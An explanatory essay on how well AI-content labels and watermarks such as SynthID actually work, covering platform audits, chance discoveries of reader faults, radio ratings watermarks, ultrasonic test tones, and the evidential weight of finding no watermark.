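Auditors usually upload fresh files from well-known generators and don't try to hide where the files came from. But much of what people see online may have been edited, passed through several apps, made with a tool that adds no mark, or deliberately stripped of its mark.

To study such content, researchers have to find AI-generated posts and judge for themselves what is real. Rijsbosch and colleagues searched for words such as "war", "trump" and "disaster", along with a few terms about AI. They examined a random sample of 500 posts, 400 of which came from the searches that did not mention AI. Among those 400 they identified 43 deepfakes, which they defined as generated or manipulated content that could pass for real. Of the 43, 14 (33%) had an AI label from the platform's labelling system. The 95% confidence interval is about 20% to 47%, which is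 below the 61% for the researchers' own uploads. Among deepfakes in the full sample of 500 with available view counts, the median was 160,000 views.

The gap suggests that upload audits overestimate how well labelling works for deceptive content. It doesn't show which step failed, because nobody knows whether the unlabelled posts ever had a mark.

Labels on the posts an audit finds are also hard to interpret, because the creator may have added them. A creator's label informs viewers, but it is not evidence that the hidden signals worked. Creators had applied about 40% of the AI labels that Rijsbosch and colleagues found on Instagram and TikTok. Their paper also summarises an August 2025 study by the non-profit AI Forensics, in which creators had labelled 30% of the posts from automated AI accounts on TikTok, and TikTok itself had labelled only 1%.

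Samples of found posts can be very small too. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* reports that 23% of the AI posts among Instagram's top search results had a label in June 2025, but that was only three posts out of 13, which is compatible with a true rate of anywhere from 8% to 50%.

Human judgement adds further uncertainty. In the 2026 study, pairs of researchers independently decided whether a post was a deepfake. They agreed 84% of the time and settled the rest by discussion. They counted a post as AI-generated only if they saw clear signs, so they probably missed the most realistic fakes. The platform had put AI labels on five posts in which the researchers found no clear signs of AI. It may have detected something they couldn't see, or may have labelled genuine footage by mistake.

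### False positives

Upload audits can't measure how often platforms wrongly label genuine content as AI-generated, because the auditors posted only AI-generated content. To measure these false positives, auditors would also have to post genuine photographs and videos, including some that people had edited in ordinary ways.

Complaints from photographers and artists could expose some of these errors, since they can see the labels on their own work and know when they are wrong. But *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (Gao, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), which studied the policies of 40 platforms in spring 2025, found that only Pinterest and Vimeo offered an appeal to people whose human-made work had received an AI label. YouTube has since begun to let creators remove labels from its internal detection system, though not those based on signals it considers more reliable. Facebook's new rule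 could make such mistakes more harmful, because a genuine photograph that its software mistook for unlabelled AI content might reach fewer people.

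## Failures that came to light by chance

Planned audits find the faults that somebody thought to look for. People have found others by chance, usually because they knew something about a file or a sound that didn't fit the result. Two of the four cases below involve Google's watermark reader. The other two involve a code hidden in radio broadcasts and a test tone in public buildings. These imperceptible channels are older and unrelated to AI, and people have argued about their faults for years.

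### The verdict on the first file

In summer 2026, fact-checkers at the website Lead Stories asked Google's Gemini chatbot more than once whether a video had a SynthID watermark. Gemini first reported a watermark, but in later chats it reported none. The file was the same each time, so at least one answer was wrong. If the fact-checkers had asked only once, they would have had no reason to doubt the answer.

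In *Warning*, Schenk describes the test that followed. He had Gemini generate a picture of a confused-looking robot and animate it into a short video. He also took an ordinary photograph and recorded a clip of a person with a camera. He opened four separate chats, uploaded one file to each, and asked whether the file had a SynthID watermark. After Gemini answered, he uploaded a second file of the opposite kind to the same chat and repeated the question.

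| First file | Second file | Gemini's verdict on the second file | Type of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photograph | AI image | No watermark | False negative |
| AI image | Real photograph | Watermark | False positive |
| AI video | Real video | Watermark | False positive |
| Real video | AI video | No watermark | False negative |

In all four chats, Gemini repeated its verdict on the first file. Four chats are a small sample, and coin flips would have produced four matches one time in sixteen. But several of Schenk's colleagues got the same result with other files, including when they uploaded an image first and a video second.

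Users assumed that each verdict was about the file they had just uploaded. After every question, Gemini briefly showed a notice that it was connecting to a detection tool, which reinforced this assumption. Schenk suspected that the fault was in the link between the detector and the chatbot. This is plausible because the verdicts on the first files were correct.

Many users could never have noticed the fault, because anyone who checked one file per chat or uploaded ten AI images in a row would have got the right answer. It mattered most to people who checked a suspicious picture and a trusted version of it in the same chat, as a journalist might naturally do.

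Schenk advised readers to start a new chat for each file and reported the problem to Google. On 16 July, a Google representative told Lead Stories that the company had rolled out a fix worldwide, and the site's tests appeared to confirm it. Schenk's account doesn't establish when the fault began, so the number of wrong verdicts before the fix is unknown. Anyone who had relied on a verdict from before the fix would have had to repeat the check to learn whether it was wrong.

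### Three answers about one White House image

In January 2026, the White House posted a picture on X of the activist Nekima Levy Armstrong crying during her arrest. Less than an hour earlier, Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem had posted a photo of the same scene in which Levy Armstrong looked composed. The Intercept's *Google’s AI Detection Tool Can’t Decide* describes its journalists' attempts to find out whether someone had altered the White House's picture with Google's AI.

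The Intercept uploaded three files to Gemini: the White House picture, a cropped and re-encoded copy of it, and Noem's photo. Gemini replied that, based on SynthID's results, the first two had probably been generated or modified with Google AI, and that Noem's appeared to be the original. The Intercept published a story reporting these results.

A few hours later, a Google spokesperson said the company could not reproduce the result and asked the journalists to try again. This time Gemini's response didn't mention SynthID, although the journalists had asked for it by name, and called the White House picture "an authentic photograph". When they tried a third time, less than an hour later, Gemini's response was that, according to SynthID, the picture was not made with Google AI.

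The second answer was wrong, because the picture was not authentic. Levy Armstrong's lawyer, who was at the scene, said she had not cried, and the White House did not dispute that the picture was doctored. But this answer may not have come from the watermark reader. It described Levy Armstrong as looking stoic, although the question was about the picture that showed her crying. Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* suggests that users ask Gemini questions such as "Is this a real video?", which a watermark reader can't answer. A chatbot can still answer by interpreting the picture itself, and a user may not realise that it hasn't checked for a watermark.

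It is much harder to say whether the first or the third answer was wrong. The outside evidence showed that someone had altered the picture, but not which software they had used. If they used Google's, the watermark should have been there and the third check missed it. If they used another company's, the third answer was right and the first was a false positive. At the time, outsiders could not easily check for a SynthID watermark except through Google's tools.

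Google's staff could not reproduce the first result either, even after The Intercept sent them the files. This makes a false positive somewhat more likely, but the staff were presumably using the same detection system, which could have missed the same watermark every time. The fault that Schenk found in July might explain the third answer if the journalists had already uploaded an unmarked file in that chat. It does not explain the first answer, which came in a chat where Gemini gave different verdicts on different files.

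The journalists had saved screenshots but not the exact wording of their first question, which Google repeatedly asked for. They gave the company information about the prompt and files so it could search its own records. A Google manager eventually replied, "Sorry, don't have anything for you."

Google opened its SynthID Detector website to everyone on 7 October 2026 (Kohli, 2026, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*), so outsiders no longer have to rely on a chatbot to report the result of a SynthID check. *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes* (Novak, 2026) gives an example of a chatbot adding a false claim. Novak used Gemini to make a picture of two politicians with Grimace, a McDonald's character. Gemini then told him that Grimace had been added to a real photograph of the two men, but the whole picture was fake.

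Google runs both services, so the new website doesn't provide an independent second opinion. Two weeks after the website opened, Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, reported that Google's detector had identified five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI. The people who had posted the images denied this, and Google updated the tool after the investigation. The evidence that the detector was wrong comes mainly from those people, who knew the most about their pictures but had an interest in denying that they were fake. They could also have been mistaken, if someone else had retouched a picture before they received it.

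### The hidden code in American radio

Radio stations in the largest US markets depend on an inaudible watermark for their income. Each station's encoder adds an identifying code to its sound, and people recruited by the ratings company Nielsen wear a small device, the Portable People Meter, that records the codes it picks up. In 2015, this system measured audiences in 48 markets, while most of the others, nearly 300 in all, still relied on listeners' diaries. According to Radio World, some engineers joked that a station with a broken encoder might as well turn off its transmitter, because advertisers use the ratings.

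The code relies on auditory masking, the tendency of a sound to make quieter sounds at nearby frequencies hard or impossible to hear. A quiet tone that is obvious in a silent room can be inaudible under music. The encoder estimates how much code the programme will mask at each moment and adds no more than that. During silence it can't add any. At a 2015 broadcasting conference, the audio developer Cornelius Gould compared the code to a needle in a haystack, Radio World reported.

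Quiet speech provides less cover than loud music, so the code has to be fainter. Speech also has gaps, which can cut a code tone short. Barry Blesser, an audio engineer who spoke at the same conference, said that a typical watermark tone needs to last about 400 milliseconds for a clean reading and that no processing can decode one shorter than 25 milliseconds. A shorter tone has less energy and a less distinct frequency. A tone that lasts T seconds spreads over a band roughly 1/T hertz wide, which is 2.5 hertz for 400 milliseconds but 40 hertz for 25 milliseconds. If the code uses closely spaced frequencies to represent different data, the decoder can't distinguish them when the tones are too short.

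Suppose the encoder keeps the code 20 decibels below the programme, and a meter can read the code if it is no more than 10 decibels below the background noise. In a kitchen with 50 decibels of noise, the meter will read the code in music at 65 decibels. It will miss the code in speech at 55 decibels, even though the person wearing the meter can follow the speech, so that person will not be counted in the radio host's audience.

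Stations couldn't hear whether this was happening. They had monitors to confirm that the encoder was working, but a code that a monitor can read in the studio may still be too faint for a meter in a noisy kitchen. Some stations tried to make the code easier to detect by adding reverb, changing the tone of the sound or playing music under the presenters' voices. Gould said these were mostly guesses, because the stations had no tool to show the effect.

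Blesser had raised the problem in 2009 in a paper based on public documents. His general knowledge of watermarks was enough for him to predict that some voices and kinds of music would carry the code badly. Arbitron, which ran the system at the time, did not respond to Radio World's request for comment. Radio World reported that Nielsen, which later took over the system, maintained that all audio carries the code, including soft music and talk with pauses. Nielsen and Blesser could both have been right, since a code can be present but too weak for the meter to read.

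By 2015, Blesser was director of engineering at 25-Seven Systems, which had developed a device called Voltair. The device simulates how well a meter would read the code in places such as a moving car and processes the programme so that the encoder can add more code. The company began on-air trials in March 2014 and put Voltair on sale that September.

Nielsen tested Voltair and presented the results to clients in July 2015. According to an attendee's notes obtained by Radio World, meters could pick up more codes with the device when the background noise was at least as loud as the programme. Nielsen said it didn't know whether the extra codes represented "true listening". It also warned that the device could add audible flaws and give some stations an unfair advantage. In Canada, the ratings agency had already told broadcasters to switch off any Voltairs until it had finished its tests.

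Voltair's supporters believed that the meters had been missing real listeners, while Nielsen worried that they would now count people who weren't listening. Raising the code's volume could fix the first problem and cause the second. If a device raised the code by 15 decibels in the imaginary kitchen, the meter would correctly record the person listening to speech at 55 decibels. It would also record a radio at 46 decibels, which is quieter than the noise, even if the wearer could not make out a word.

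Blesser suggested that stations test their audio processing by using one setting in odd minutes and another in even minutes, then comparing the audience figures about three weeks later. This is a good way to find out whether processing changes the ratings, because both settings run with much the same programmes and listeners. But it can't show which figure is closer to the real audience. That would require separate evidence of who was listening and a rule for whether hearing a radio through loud noise counts.

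Both companies had money at stake. Voltair's list price was $15,000, and 25-Seven had sold about 650 units by July 2015, worth nearly $10 million at that price. Nielsen's ratings would be worth less if clients thought its meters missed listeners, or if a station could raise its score by buying a Voltair. Gould and Blesser worked for companies in the group that made Voltair, and said they had no specific knowledge of Nielsen's watermark. The group's chief executive sent a memo titled "Nielsen Schmielsen!" in reply to Nielsen's advice that clients not use the device until Nielsen had finished testing.

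Nielsen then announced a denser code and, if the industry agreed, a stronger one, along with a new studio monitor. Radio World reported that the monitor would use the same detection logic as the meters, so a station could see the quality of its encoding and not only whether its encoder was switched on. The new code went live in Washington and Baltimore on 12 October 2015, according to Radio World's *Nielsen Announces Enhanced CBET Upgrade Schedule*. Other markets were to follow in November and December, and the new monitors in 2016.

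Country Aircheck's *Enhanced For Your Pleasure* reported that the new code improved detection in Nielsen's own tests, especially in noisy places. This is good evidence that the old code could be improved, but it does not establish how many listeners the old system had missed, because a stronger code also makes it easier to record people who are not really listening.

The dispute continued after the upgrade. Telos Alliance, which sells Voltair, described the new code as Nielsen's response to the device in *Voltair .... Still Gives You a Ratings Advantage* (2016). Nielsen had told clients it had been working on its encoding for more than a year. RBR + TVBR, a trade publication, reported that Nielsen still did not support Voltair but had not stopped stations from using it.

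### Test tones that some people can hear

Railway stations, museums and shopping centres use loudspeakers to tell people to leave in an emergency. To check that the loudspeakers still work, many systems play a continuous or pulsed tone at about 20 kHz and report a fault if it is missing from part of the system. Acoustics Engineering's *Pilot tones in evacuation systems* describes these tones as beyond the range of human hearing.

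Engineers had used ultrasonic monitoring tones for more than 40 years, mostly on the assumption that the public did not notice them. According to *Potential Audibility and Effects of Ultrasonic Surveillance Monitoring*, designers of these systems generally assumed this because most of them had never heard the tones or felt any effect from them. The monitoring could work exactly as intended even though the assumption was false. Testing the equipment would not have exposed the mistake, because the equipment cannot check what people hear.

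People with sensitive high-frequency hearing could notice the tones directly, and others could see them on a smartphone, using free software that plots the frequencies its microphone picks up, including some above 20 kHz. *Ultrasonic investigations in shopping centres* (2024), a blog post, describes a screeching, tinnitus-like sensation near the loudspeakers in a shopping centre and includes a plot with peaks at about 19.6 and 20 kHz.

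For *Public exposure to ultrasound and very-high frequency sound in air*, Fletcher, Lloyd Jones and colleagues asked the public to send in smartphone recordings. Between April 2016 and April 2017 they received evidence of 88 sources of very high-frequency sound, 78 of them in the UK. About 70% appeared to be public address systems. They then used a calibrated microphone to measure seven of these systems, five in railway stations and two in museums. At the loudest position they recorded for each system, the level near 20 kHz was between 61 and 75 decibels.

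The average hearing threshold at 20 kHz is about 65 decibels for people aged 5 to 19 and 85 decibels for people in their twenties, so an average teenager could probably hear four of the seven systems and an average 25-year-old none. The most sensitive 5% in either group could probably hear all seven. These comparisons are approximate, because the thresholds come from tests with headphones and the tones in the stations had a slightly higher frequency, 20.8 kHz.

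Some members of the public blamed the tones for headaches, nausea and dizziness. In 2018, a team including the same researchers published two experiments on these complaints, one using tones that the participants could not hear and the other using audible tones.

The experiment on inaudible tones was double-blind, so neither the participants nor the researchers knew when the tone was on. In *Effects of very high-frequency sound and ultrasound on humans part II*, Fletcher, Lloyd-Jones and colleagues recruited eight people who had attributed symptoms to high-frequency sound and 32 with no history of such symptoms. They measured each person's hearing threshold at 20 kHz and set the tone at least 15 decibels below it, at an average of about 84 decibels. Each person had one 20-minute session with the tone and one without it, and rated their symptoms from 0 to 10.

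The tone had no significant effect on overall discomfort or any individual symptom in either group. Participants also could not tell which session had the tone. In the larger group, 22% were right about both sessions, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers separately ran short repeated trials of a 94-decibel tone on the person who reported the strongest symptoms, and again found no effect.

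In two further sessions no tone played, but a screen read "Ultrasound ON" in one and "Ultrasound OFF" in the other. This tested for a nocebo effect, in which people feel worse because they expect to. When the screen read "ON", the larger group rated ear pain 0.27 points higher and dizziness 0.2 higher, and the smaller group rated tinnitus half a point higher. These effects are small, and the researchers did not correct for having tested many symptoms. Six participants said afterwards that they had suspected the screen was misleading, which could have weakened the effect.

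The null result is more convincing for people without a history of symptoms. The researchers had calculated that they needed 27 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a three-point rise in discomfort. Under the same cautious assumptions, a group of eight gives only about a 36% chance. The experiment also can't rule out effects from louder tones or from a whole working day near a loudspeaker. But the average tone was louder than any of the seven measured in public, so the result is reasonable evidence that 20 minutes near such a loudspeaker doesn't make most people ill if they can't hear it.

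The results were different when people could hear the tone. In *Effects of very high-frequency sound and ultrasound on humans part I*, Fletcher, Lloyd Jones and colleagues played each participant a high tone, between about 13 and 20 kHz, and a 1 kHz tone, both 25 decibels above the person's threshold. The high tone caused more discomfort, by 0.3 points among the 32 people with no history of symptoms and by 1.9 points among the ten who had reported symptoms. These ten also found it more annoying, by 2.6 points, and had more difficulty concentrating, by 3.5 points. Neither group had significant nausea, pain or tinnitus, and performance on an attention test did not differ between the tones.

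Participants in this experiment could tell when the tone was playing, so those who already disliked high-pitched sound may have rated it more harshly. Together, the two studies still suggest that audible tones can annoy people and make it harder to concentrate, while the evidence for harm from inaudible tones is weak. Some complaints may therefore come from people who can hear a sound that the system's designers thought was inaudible.

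Feedback from outsiders led to at least one change. Researchers measured an unusually loud tone of 94 decibels in a railway station and told the operator. When they returned, the tone was down to 75 decibels, about one-eightieth of the power. Fletcher and colleagues also sent a short report to the owner or manager of each site they measured.

### From cases to rates

A well-documented case can prove that a kind of failure happens. Schenk's test was enough to show that a chatbot could attach a watermark verdict to the wrong file. A case can also reveal or narrow down the cause and give engineers something to fix.

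We can't work out how often such failures happen from the ones found by chance, because people rarely report the checks that went right and can't report the faults they never noticed. Suppose outsiders discover ten faults in watermark readers in a year. There were about 20 faults if outsiders find half of them and about 500 if they find one in fifty, but the ten reports would look the same in either case.

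The faults that people discover are also unlikely to be typical. Lead Stories became suspicious because Gemini gave contradictory answers. If it had missed the watermark in the video every time, its answers would have been consistent and the fact-checkers might have believed them. False positives on genuine pictures are also more likely to be discovered than missed fakes, since someone who posts a fake has no reason to complain when it goes undetected.

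Of the four cases, the loudspeaker tones are the only one in which researchers can compare chance reports with a broader survey. Fletcher and colleagues started from sounds the public had noticed and chose sources that seemed loud, and even the quietest of their seven systems reached 61 decibels. They also cite Mapp's survey of 50 systems, in which most were below 55 decibels at 20 kHz and only five reached 75 or more. Someone who knew only about the reported systems would have thought the typical tone was much louder than it is.

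## What the absence of a warning proves

Most people encounter an imperceptible channel only as silence. They see a picture without a label, or a reader reports "nothing found", and they have to decide what that tells them. Someone who feels reassured is relying on an argument like this:

1. If the picture were AI-made, the channel would give a warning (a label, or a positive report from a reader).
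2. The channel gives no warning.
3. So the picture is probably not AI-made.

### Testing the first premise

If the first premise means that the channel warns about every AI picture, it is false, since audits found many AI pictures without labels. It is more realistic to say that the channel would *probably* warn, but then the conclusion no longer follows automatically. A similar argument about a lottery shows why: "If Anna had bought a ticket, she would probably not have won. She won, so she probably didn't buy a ticket." The conclusion is absurd because people without tickets are even less likely to win.

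The lottery argument goes wrong by considering only one of the two possibilities. Under a principle that philosophers call the law of likelihood, an observation favours whichever hypothesis makes it more probable, and the ratio of the two probabilities measures how strongly. Let s be the share of AI pictures that get a warning, and f the share of other pictures that get one by mistake. Then:

odds of AI after silence = odds of AI before × (1 − s) / (1 − f)

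If s is larger than f, silence makes it less likely that the picture is AI-made. The slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is therefore wrong about any channel that works at all. An essay on the website Read the Sequences gives the general reason. The probability before looking is a weighted average of the probabilities after each possible result, so if a warning would raise the probability, silence must lower it, though perhaps only slightly. The essay's example is gaps in the fossil record, which are weak evidence against a species because few animals leave fossils.

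An instrument can also work perfectly and still be unable to detect what people are looking for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998) describes a particle detector whose original design recorded an event only if it produced a muon, a heavier relative of the electron. Physicists later wanted to find events called neutral currents, which don't produce muons, so until the team changed the design, the detector would have recorded none however many occurred. Similarly, a platform that checks only for signed metadata will find nothing in a picture that carries only a watermark.

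### A worked example

Suppose that half of the pictures on a platform are AI-made. Generators mark 60% of these, 80% of the marks survive until upload, the platform's software reads 99% of the surviving marks, and the platform shows a label for 67% of its findings. If there are no false positives, the share of AI pictures that get a label is:

s = 0.60 × 0.80 × 0.99 × 0.67 ≈ 0.32

The other 68% of AI pictures get no label, and neither do any of the genuine ones. Out of 1,000 pictures, about 341 are unlabelled AI pictures and 500 are unlabelled genuine ones. An unlabelled picture therefore has a 341/841, or about 41%, chance of being AI-made, which is only nine percentage points lower than the 50% chance before checking for a label.

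Raising the reader's success rate from 99% to 100% would leave the probability that a picture without a warning is AI-made at about 41%, while getting every generator to mark its pictures would lower it to 32%. For the absence of a warning to lower the probability from 50% to 5%, the channel would have to flag nearly 95% of AI pictures. If all four steps were equally reliable, each would have to succeed almost 99% of the time.

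How much the absence of a warning proves also depends on what the user knows about the picture. The table starts from a 50% chance that the picture is AI-generated in every case.

| Situation | AI pictures that get a warning | Chance of AI after silence |
|---|---|---|
| The channel described above | 32% | 41% |
| The same channel, but every generator marks its pictures | 53% | 32% |
| The same channel, but only 20% of marks survive because people try to remove them | 8% | 48% |
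| An original file, either from a generator that always marks or from a camera, checked directly with a reader | 99% | 1% |
| A dead channel | 0% | 50% |

Finding nothing is therefore strong evidence in the fourth case and almost no evidence in the third. Unfortunately, the third case is the closest to deliberate deception, which is where people most want an answer.

The starting probability matters too. In the first case, if a user had good reason to think the picture was 90% likely to be AI-made, the absence of a warning would lower that only to 86%.

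Some philosophers think this calculation leaves out a legitimate use of silence. In *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, Brewer discusses the view that missing evidence counts when researchers strongly expected to find it. Researchers who study the distant past rarely have such expectations, yet they still argue from missing evidence. Brewer defends this because it gives them a framework for investigating related assumptions. A fact-checker could likewise treat silence as a reason to find out whether the app that sent the picture removes metadata or whether the suspected generator adds a watermark. That seems a good way to plan an investigation, but it doesn't make the silence stronger evidence about the picture.

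### A broken channel or nothing to report

The calculation so far assumes that the user knows whether the channel works. Usually the user doesn't, and a single silent result is very weak evidence about it. With the rates above, a working channel is silent for 84% of all pictures and a dead one for 100%. If a user thought beforehand that there was a 10% chance the channel was dead, one silent result would raise that only to about 12%.

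A run of pictures without a warning is stronger evidence that the channel is dead if AI pictures are common. After 20 independent pictures without a warning, the chance that the channel is dead would rise from 10% to 78%. But if only 1% of the pictures were AI-made, it would rise only to about 11%, because a working channel would also give no warning for nearly every picture.

The loudspeaker systems described earlier avoid this problem. Their test tone should always be present, so its absence indicates a fault. When a channel marks only AI content, the absence of a mark could also indicate a fault, but it is the correct result for every genuine picture.

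The operator of a platform can see much more than any one user. If the platform receives 10,000 pictures a day, the operator should expect about 1,590 warnings, and chance alone would rarely move that total by more than about 75. If the channel stopped working, the total would drop to zero, and anyone watching it would notice.

A partial fault is harder to recognise. The expected number of warnings is:

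W = N × a × s

where N is the number of pictures, a is the share that are AI-made and s is the share of those that get a warning. Suppose an update makes the software miss a quarter of the marks it used to find. The total falls to about 1,190, far outside normal variation. But it would fall by the same amount if the share of AI pictures dropped from 50% to 37.5%. The count reveals the product of a and s, not either one separately.

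The share of AI pictures and the channel's sensitivity can also change in opposite directions. If the share rose from 50% to 62.5% while the channel lost a fifth of its sensitivity, the number of warnings would stay the same. The operator might take the steady count as a sign that the channel was still working properly, although 1,250 more AI pictures a day would be getting through without a label.

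The timing of a drop in warnings, and which pictures it affects, can help to separate the explanations. If warnings drop suddenly within minutes of a software update, the update is probably the cause, since users are unlikely to change their habits at that exact moment. If warnings disappear for one company's pictures but continue for others, a fault affecting that company's mark is more likely than a general loss of interest in AI. A slow decline is much harder to interpret, and the operator would need a separate estimate of how many pictures are AI-made.

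### Watermarks that nobody can detect without the key

An outsider without the official reader might still find traces of most watermarks, for example by training software on marked and unmarked pictures. Cryptographers have designed watermarks meant to prevent this. *SoK* (2024), a survey of watermarking, calls a scheme undetectable if nobody without the key can feasibly tell the marked model's output from the unmarked model's, even by making many requests and choosing each one based on earlier answers.

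The first such watermark for AI images came from Gunn, Zhao and Song, in *An Undetectable Watermark for Generative Image Models*. It works with diffusion models, which start from a long list of random numbers and gradually turn this noise into a picture. The numbers follow a bell curve centred on zero, so each is equally likely to be positive or negative. The watermark keeps their sizes but sets their signs:

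zᵢ = cᵢ × |yᵢ|

Here yᵢ is an ordinary random number and cᵢ is a sign, +1 or −1, taken from a secret code. The signs look like coin flips to anyone without the key.

The key identifies small groups of positions in the list. The code makes the signs in each group multiply to a particular result, such as +1, more often than chance would. To check a picture, the reader runs the generation process backwards to estimate the original noise, then tests whether unusually many groups give the expected product. Someone without the key doesn't know which positions belong together. With 16,000 positions and groups of seven, there would be about 5 × 10²⁵ possible groups to try.

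Larger groups make the pattern harder to find but also easier to misread. If the reader recovers each sign independently with 90% accuracy, it gets the product of three signs right about 76% of the time and the product of seven about 60%.

Gunn and colleagues prove that, if the code itself looks random, no efficient test D can do much better at recognising the marked model than by guessing:

|P(D answers "marked" for the marked model) − P(D answers "marked" for the unmarked model)| ≤ a negligible amount

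"Negligible" means that the difference shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or any other power of 1/n as the list of n numbers gets longer. The proof assumes that certain mathematical problems are hard. *CLUE-MARK* (2024), another watermark for diffusion models, similarly ties detecting its mark to a cryptographic problem.

Undetectability appeals to companies because it guarantees quality. If the watermark made pictures worse by any measure that a computer can efficiently calculate, that measure could be used to detect the watermark, which the proof rules out. People should do no better, even after looking at thousands of pictures, unless they can solve problems that computers can't. A faint pattern repeated across pictures would give viewers more evidence with each one, but this watermark gives them practically no evidence, however many pictures they see.

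If a watermark is truly undetectable, outsiders who have neither the key nor access to a tool that reads the watermark can't check whether a company is still marking its pictures, however many they collect. Suppose the company switches the watermark off, deliberately or by mistake. Any efficient way of noticing the change would also be an efficient way to distinguish marked from unmarked pictures, and no such method exists for an undetectable watermark.

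Gunn and colleagues suggest giving the key only to mass distributors of information, such as Meta and X. Platforms could then filter disinformation, while ordinary customers would have less reason to avoid a generator that marks its output. But journalists, researchers and users would depend entirely on the platforms to notice a failure.

The existing system doesn't yet provide the full guarantee. Gunn and colleagues trained an image classifier that failed to learn to recognise their watermark, although it quickly learned every other watermark they tested. They still warn against using their system where undetectability is critical, because its practical settings don't meet all the conditions of the proof. They also point out that a watermark added to a finished picture can't be undetectable in this sense without further assumptions, since someone with the original can compare the two. This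 limitation applies to the version of SynthID described earlier, which alters finished images.

One alternative is a watermark with two keys, a secret one for adding the mark and a public one for checking it. *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* (2025) describes a watermark that contains a signed numerical summary of the picture. Anyone can verify the signature and compare the summary with the picture. The summary is hard to design because it must stay nearly the same after ordinary edits but differ enough between pictures that nobody can move a valid mark to another one. Public checking also lets anyone trying to remove the mark test whether they have succeeded.

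Letting outsiders use the reader without giving them the key might be a reasonable compromise. *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access* (2026) combines undetectability with protection against attackers who can submit pictures to the reader in batches. If that protection works in practice, a company would have less reason to keep its reader from outsiders.

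### Whether instruments can justify belief

Even with access to a reader, people see only a message on a screen and never perceive the watermark itself. Philosophers of science have long argued over whether instruments can justify belief in things that nobody can observe.

Bas van Fraassen's view, constructive empiricism, is that science aims at theories that are true about what people can observe, and that accepting a theory doesn't require believing the rest of it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism*, something is observable if people would observe it, without instruments, in the right circumstances. Jupiter's moons are observable because a traveller could see them from nearby, but cells are not, because the unaided eye couldn't see one from any position.

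Van Fraassen (2001) argues in *Constructive Empiricism Now* that instruments don't extend the limit of what we can observe. He gives the example of a rainbow, which many people can see and cameras can photograph, although there is no coloured arch anywhere in the sky. He calls such things "public hallucinations". The reflection of a tree in water is also only an image, but we can look at the tree and check that the two correspond. With a microscope we can see only the image, so the claim that it corresponds to a tiny animal remains an assumption. Van Fraassen thinks it is rational either to believe in the animal or to suspend judgement.

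Critics doubt that unaided sight deserves this special status. The *Constructive Empiricism* entry reports Marc Alspector-Kelly's objection that even when we look at a tree, we rely on an assumed relation between the tree and our visual experience. Martin Kusch replies that trusting an instrument takes at least two kinds of theory, one about the instrument and one about our eyes, while trusting our eyes takes only the second. This is a fair reason for more caution about instruments, but it shows only that they add a possible source of error, and a well-tested instrument could still be more reliable than a tired observer.

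Van Fraassen's limit is less of an obstacle for watermarks than it may seem, because users mostly want to know where a picture came from, and that is observable in his sense. Someone could have watched a person type a prompt and seen the picture appear. A tester who generates a picture and uploads it to a watermark reader can therefore compare the result with the picture's known origin. A user with a picture of unknown origin has only the result, but can draw on what testers learned from pictures whose origin they knew.

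### Agreement between independent instruments

Ian Hacking thought scientists had good reason to believe what microscopes show, particularly when different kinds agree. His main example in *Microscopes* is a set of small dots that appear when blood platelets are viewed with a low-powered electron microscope. The dots might have been part of the cell or produced by the microscope. Researchers placed slices of platelets on a tiny metal grid with a letter in each square, so they could find the same spot again. They photographed the slices with the electron microscope, then stained them and viewed them with a fluorescence microscope, which showed the same dots in the same arrangement.

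One microscope uses electrons that pass through the sample, and the other uses light that the stained sample gives off. Hacking argues that it would be a "preposterous coincidence" if two unrelated processes kept producing the same false patterns. His colleague Richard Skaer had expected to prove the dots were false, but changed his mind within five minutes of seeing the results.

Hacking made a second argument from the grid. Its makers draw a large lettered grid in ink, shrink it photographically and deposit metal in the same shape. Any kind of microscope then shows the original letters. Hacking says he knows the image is accurate "because we made the grid to be just that way".

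Van Fraassen replied that this assumes the point in dispute, that the shrinking worked. He also rejected the premise that persistent agreement must have a true explanation. *Ground Truth and Virtual Reality* (2022) calls his reply "formally correct yet fundamentally unsatisfying", which seems right. A determined sceptic can resist Hacking's arguments that the tiny letters are real, but even the sceptic would expect the next microscope to show them. That kind of reliability is enough for someone who uses a watermark reader.

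Hacking's argument gives much less support to a report that nothing was found. Two microscopes are unlikely to produce the same detailed arrangement of dots by accident, but two broken microscopes will easily both produce a blank image. Similarly, two readers who recover the same long message from a picture have probably found a real mark, but two who find nothing may both have failed to detect one.

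### The experimenters' regress

The sociologist Harry Collins raised a deeper difficulty about how anyone knows an instrument works. His main case was the search for gravitational waves, faint disturbances that Einstein's theory predicts. In 1969 the physicist Joseph Weber claimed to have detected about seven signals a day with a large aluminium bar, but six other experiments found none.

Whether Weber's gravitational wave detector was good depended on whether it gave the right result. But nobody knew the right result, and finding out required a good detector. Collins called this circle the experimenters' regress. In *Detecting Gravitational Radiation*, Feiten recounts that Collins interviewed scientists and found that they also judged the experiments by their colleagues' reputation, personality and university. Collins concluded that no set of scientific criteria could settle the matter.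 Feiten objects that scientists may use other criteria even when scientific ones are available, so the interviews can't prove that there were no scientific criteria to use.

The philosopher Allan Franklin answered that calibration can break the circle. The critics put pulses of known energy into their detectors, and the detectors picked them up. Weber's method of analysis missed such pulses, even when his critics applied it. The critics also exchanged data and programs, and tried Weber's method on their own data without finding his signals. Weber had admitted to a programming error that created false matches between his two detectors. He had also reported matches between recordings made four hours apart.

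Calibration made the critics' null results informative. A detector that has never registered anything might be broken, but if it registers artificial pulses and then finds no natural ones, that is evidence that there were none strong enough for it to detect. The pulses helped to establish s, as defined earlier, without anyone having to know whether gravitational waves existed.

Collins replied that calibration works only if the artificial signal affects the instrument in nearly the same way as the real one. An electrical pulse acts on one end of the bar, while a gravitational wave would act on all of it. On his page at Cardiff University, Collins adds that Weber could have rejected tests that used the gravity of moving weights, since the weights were close to the bar and had a different kind of effect.

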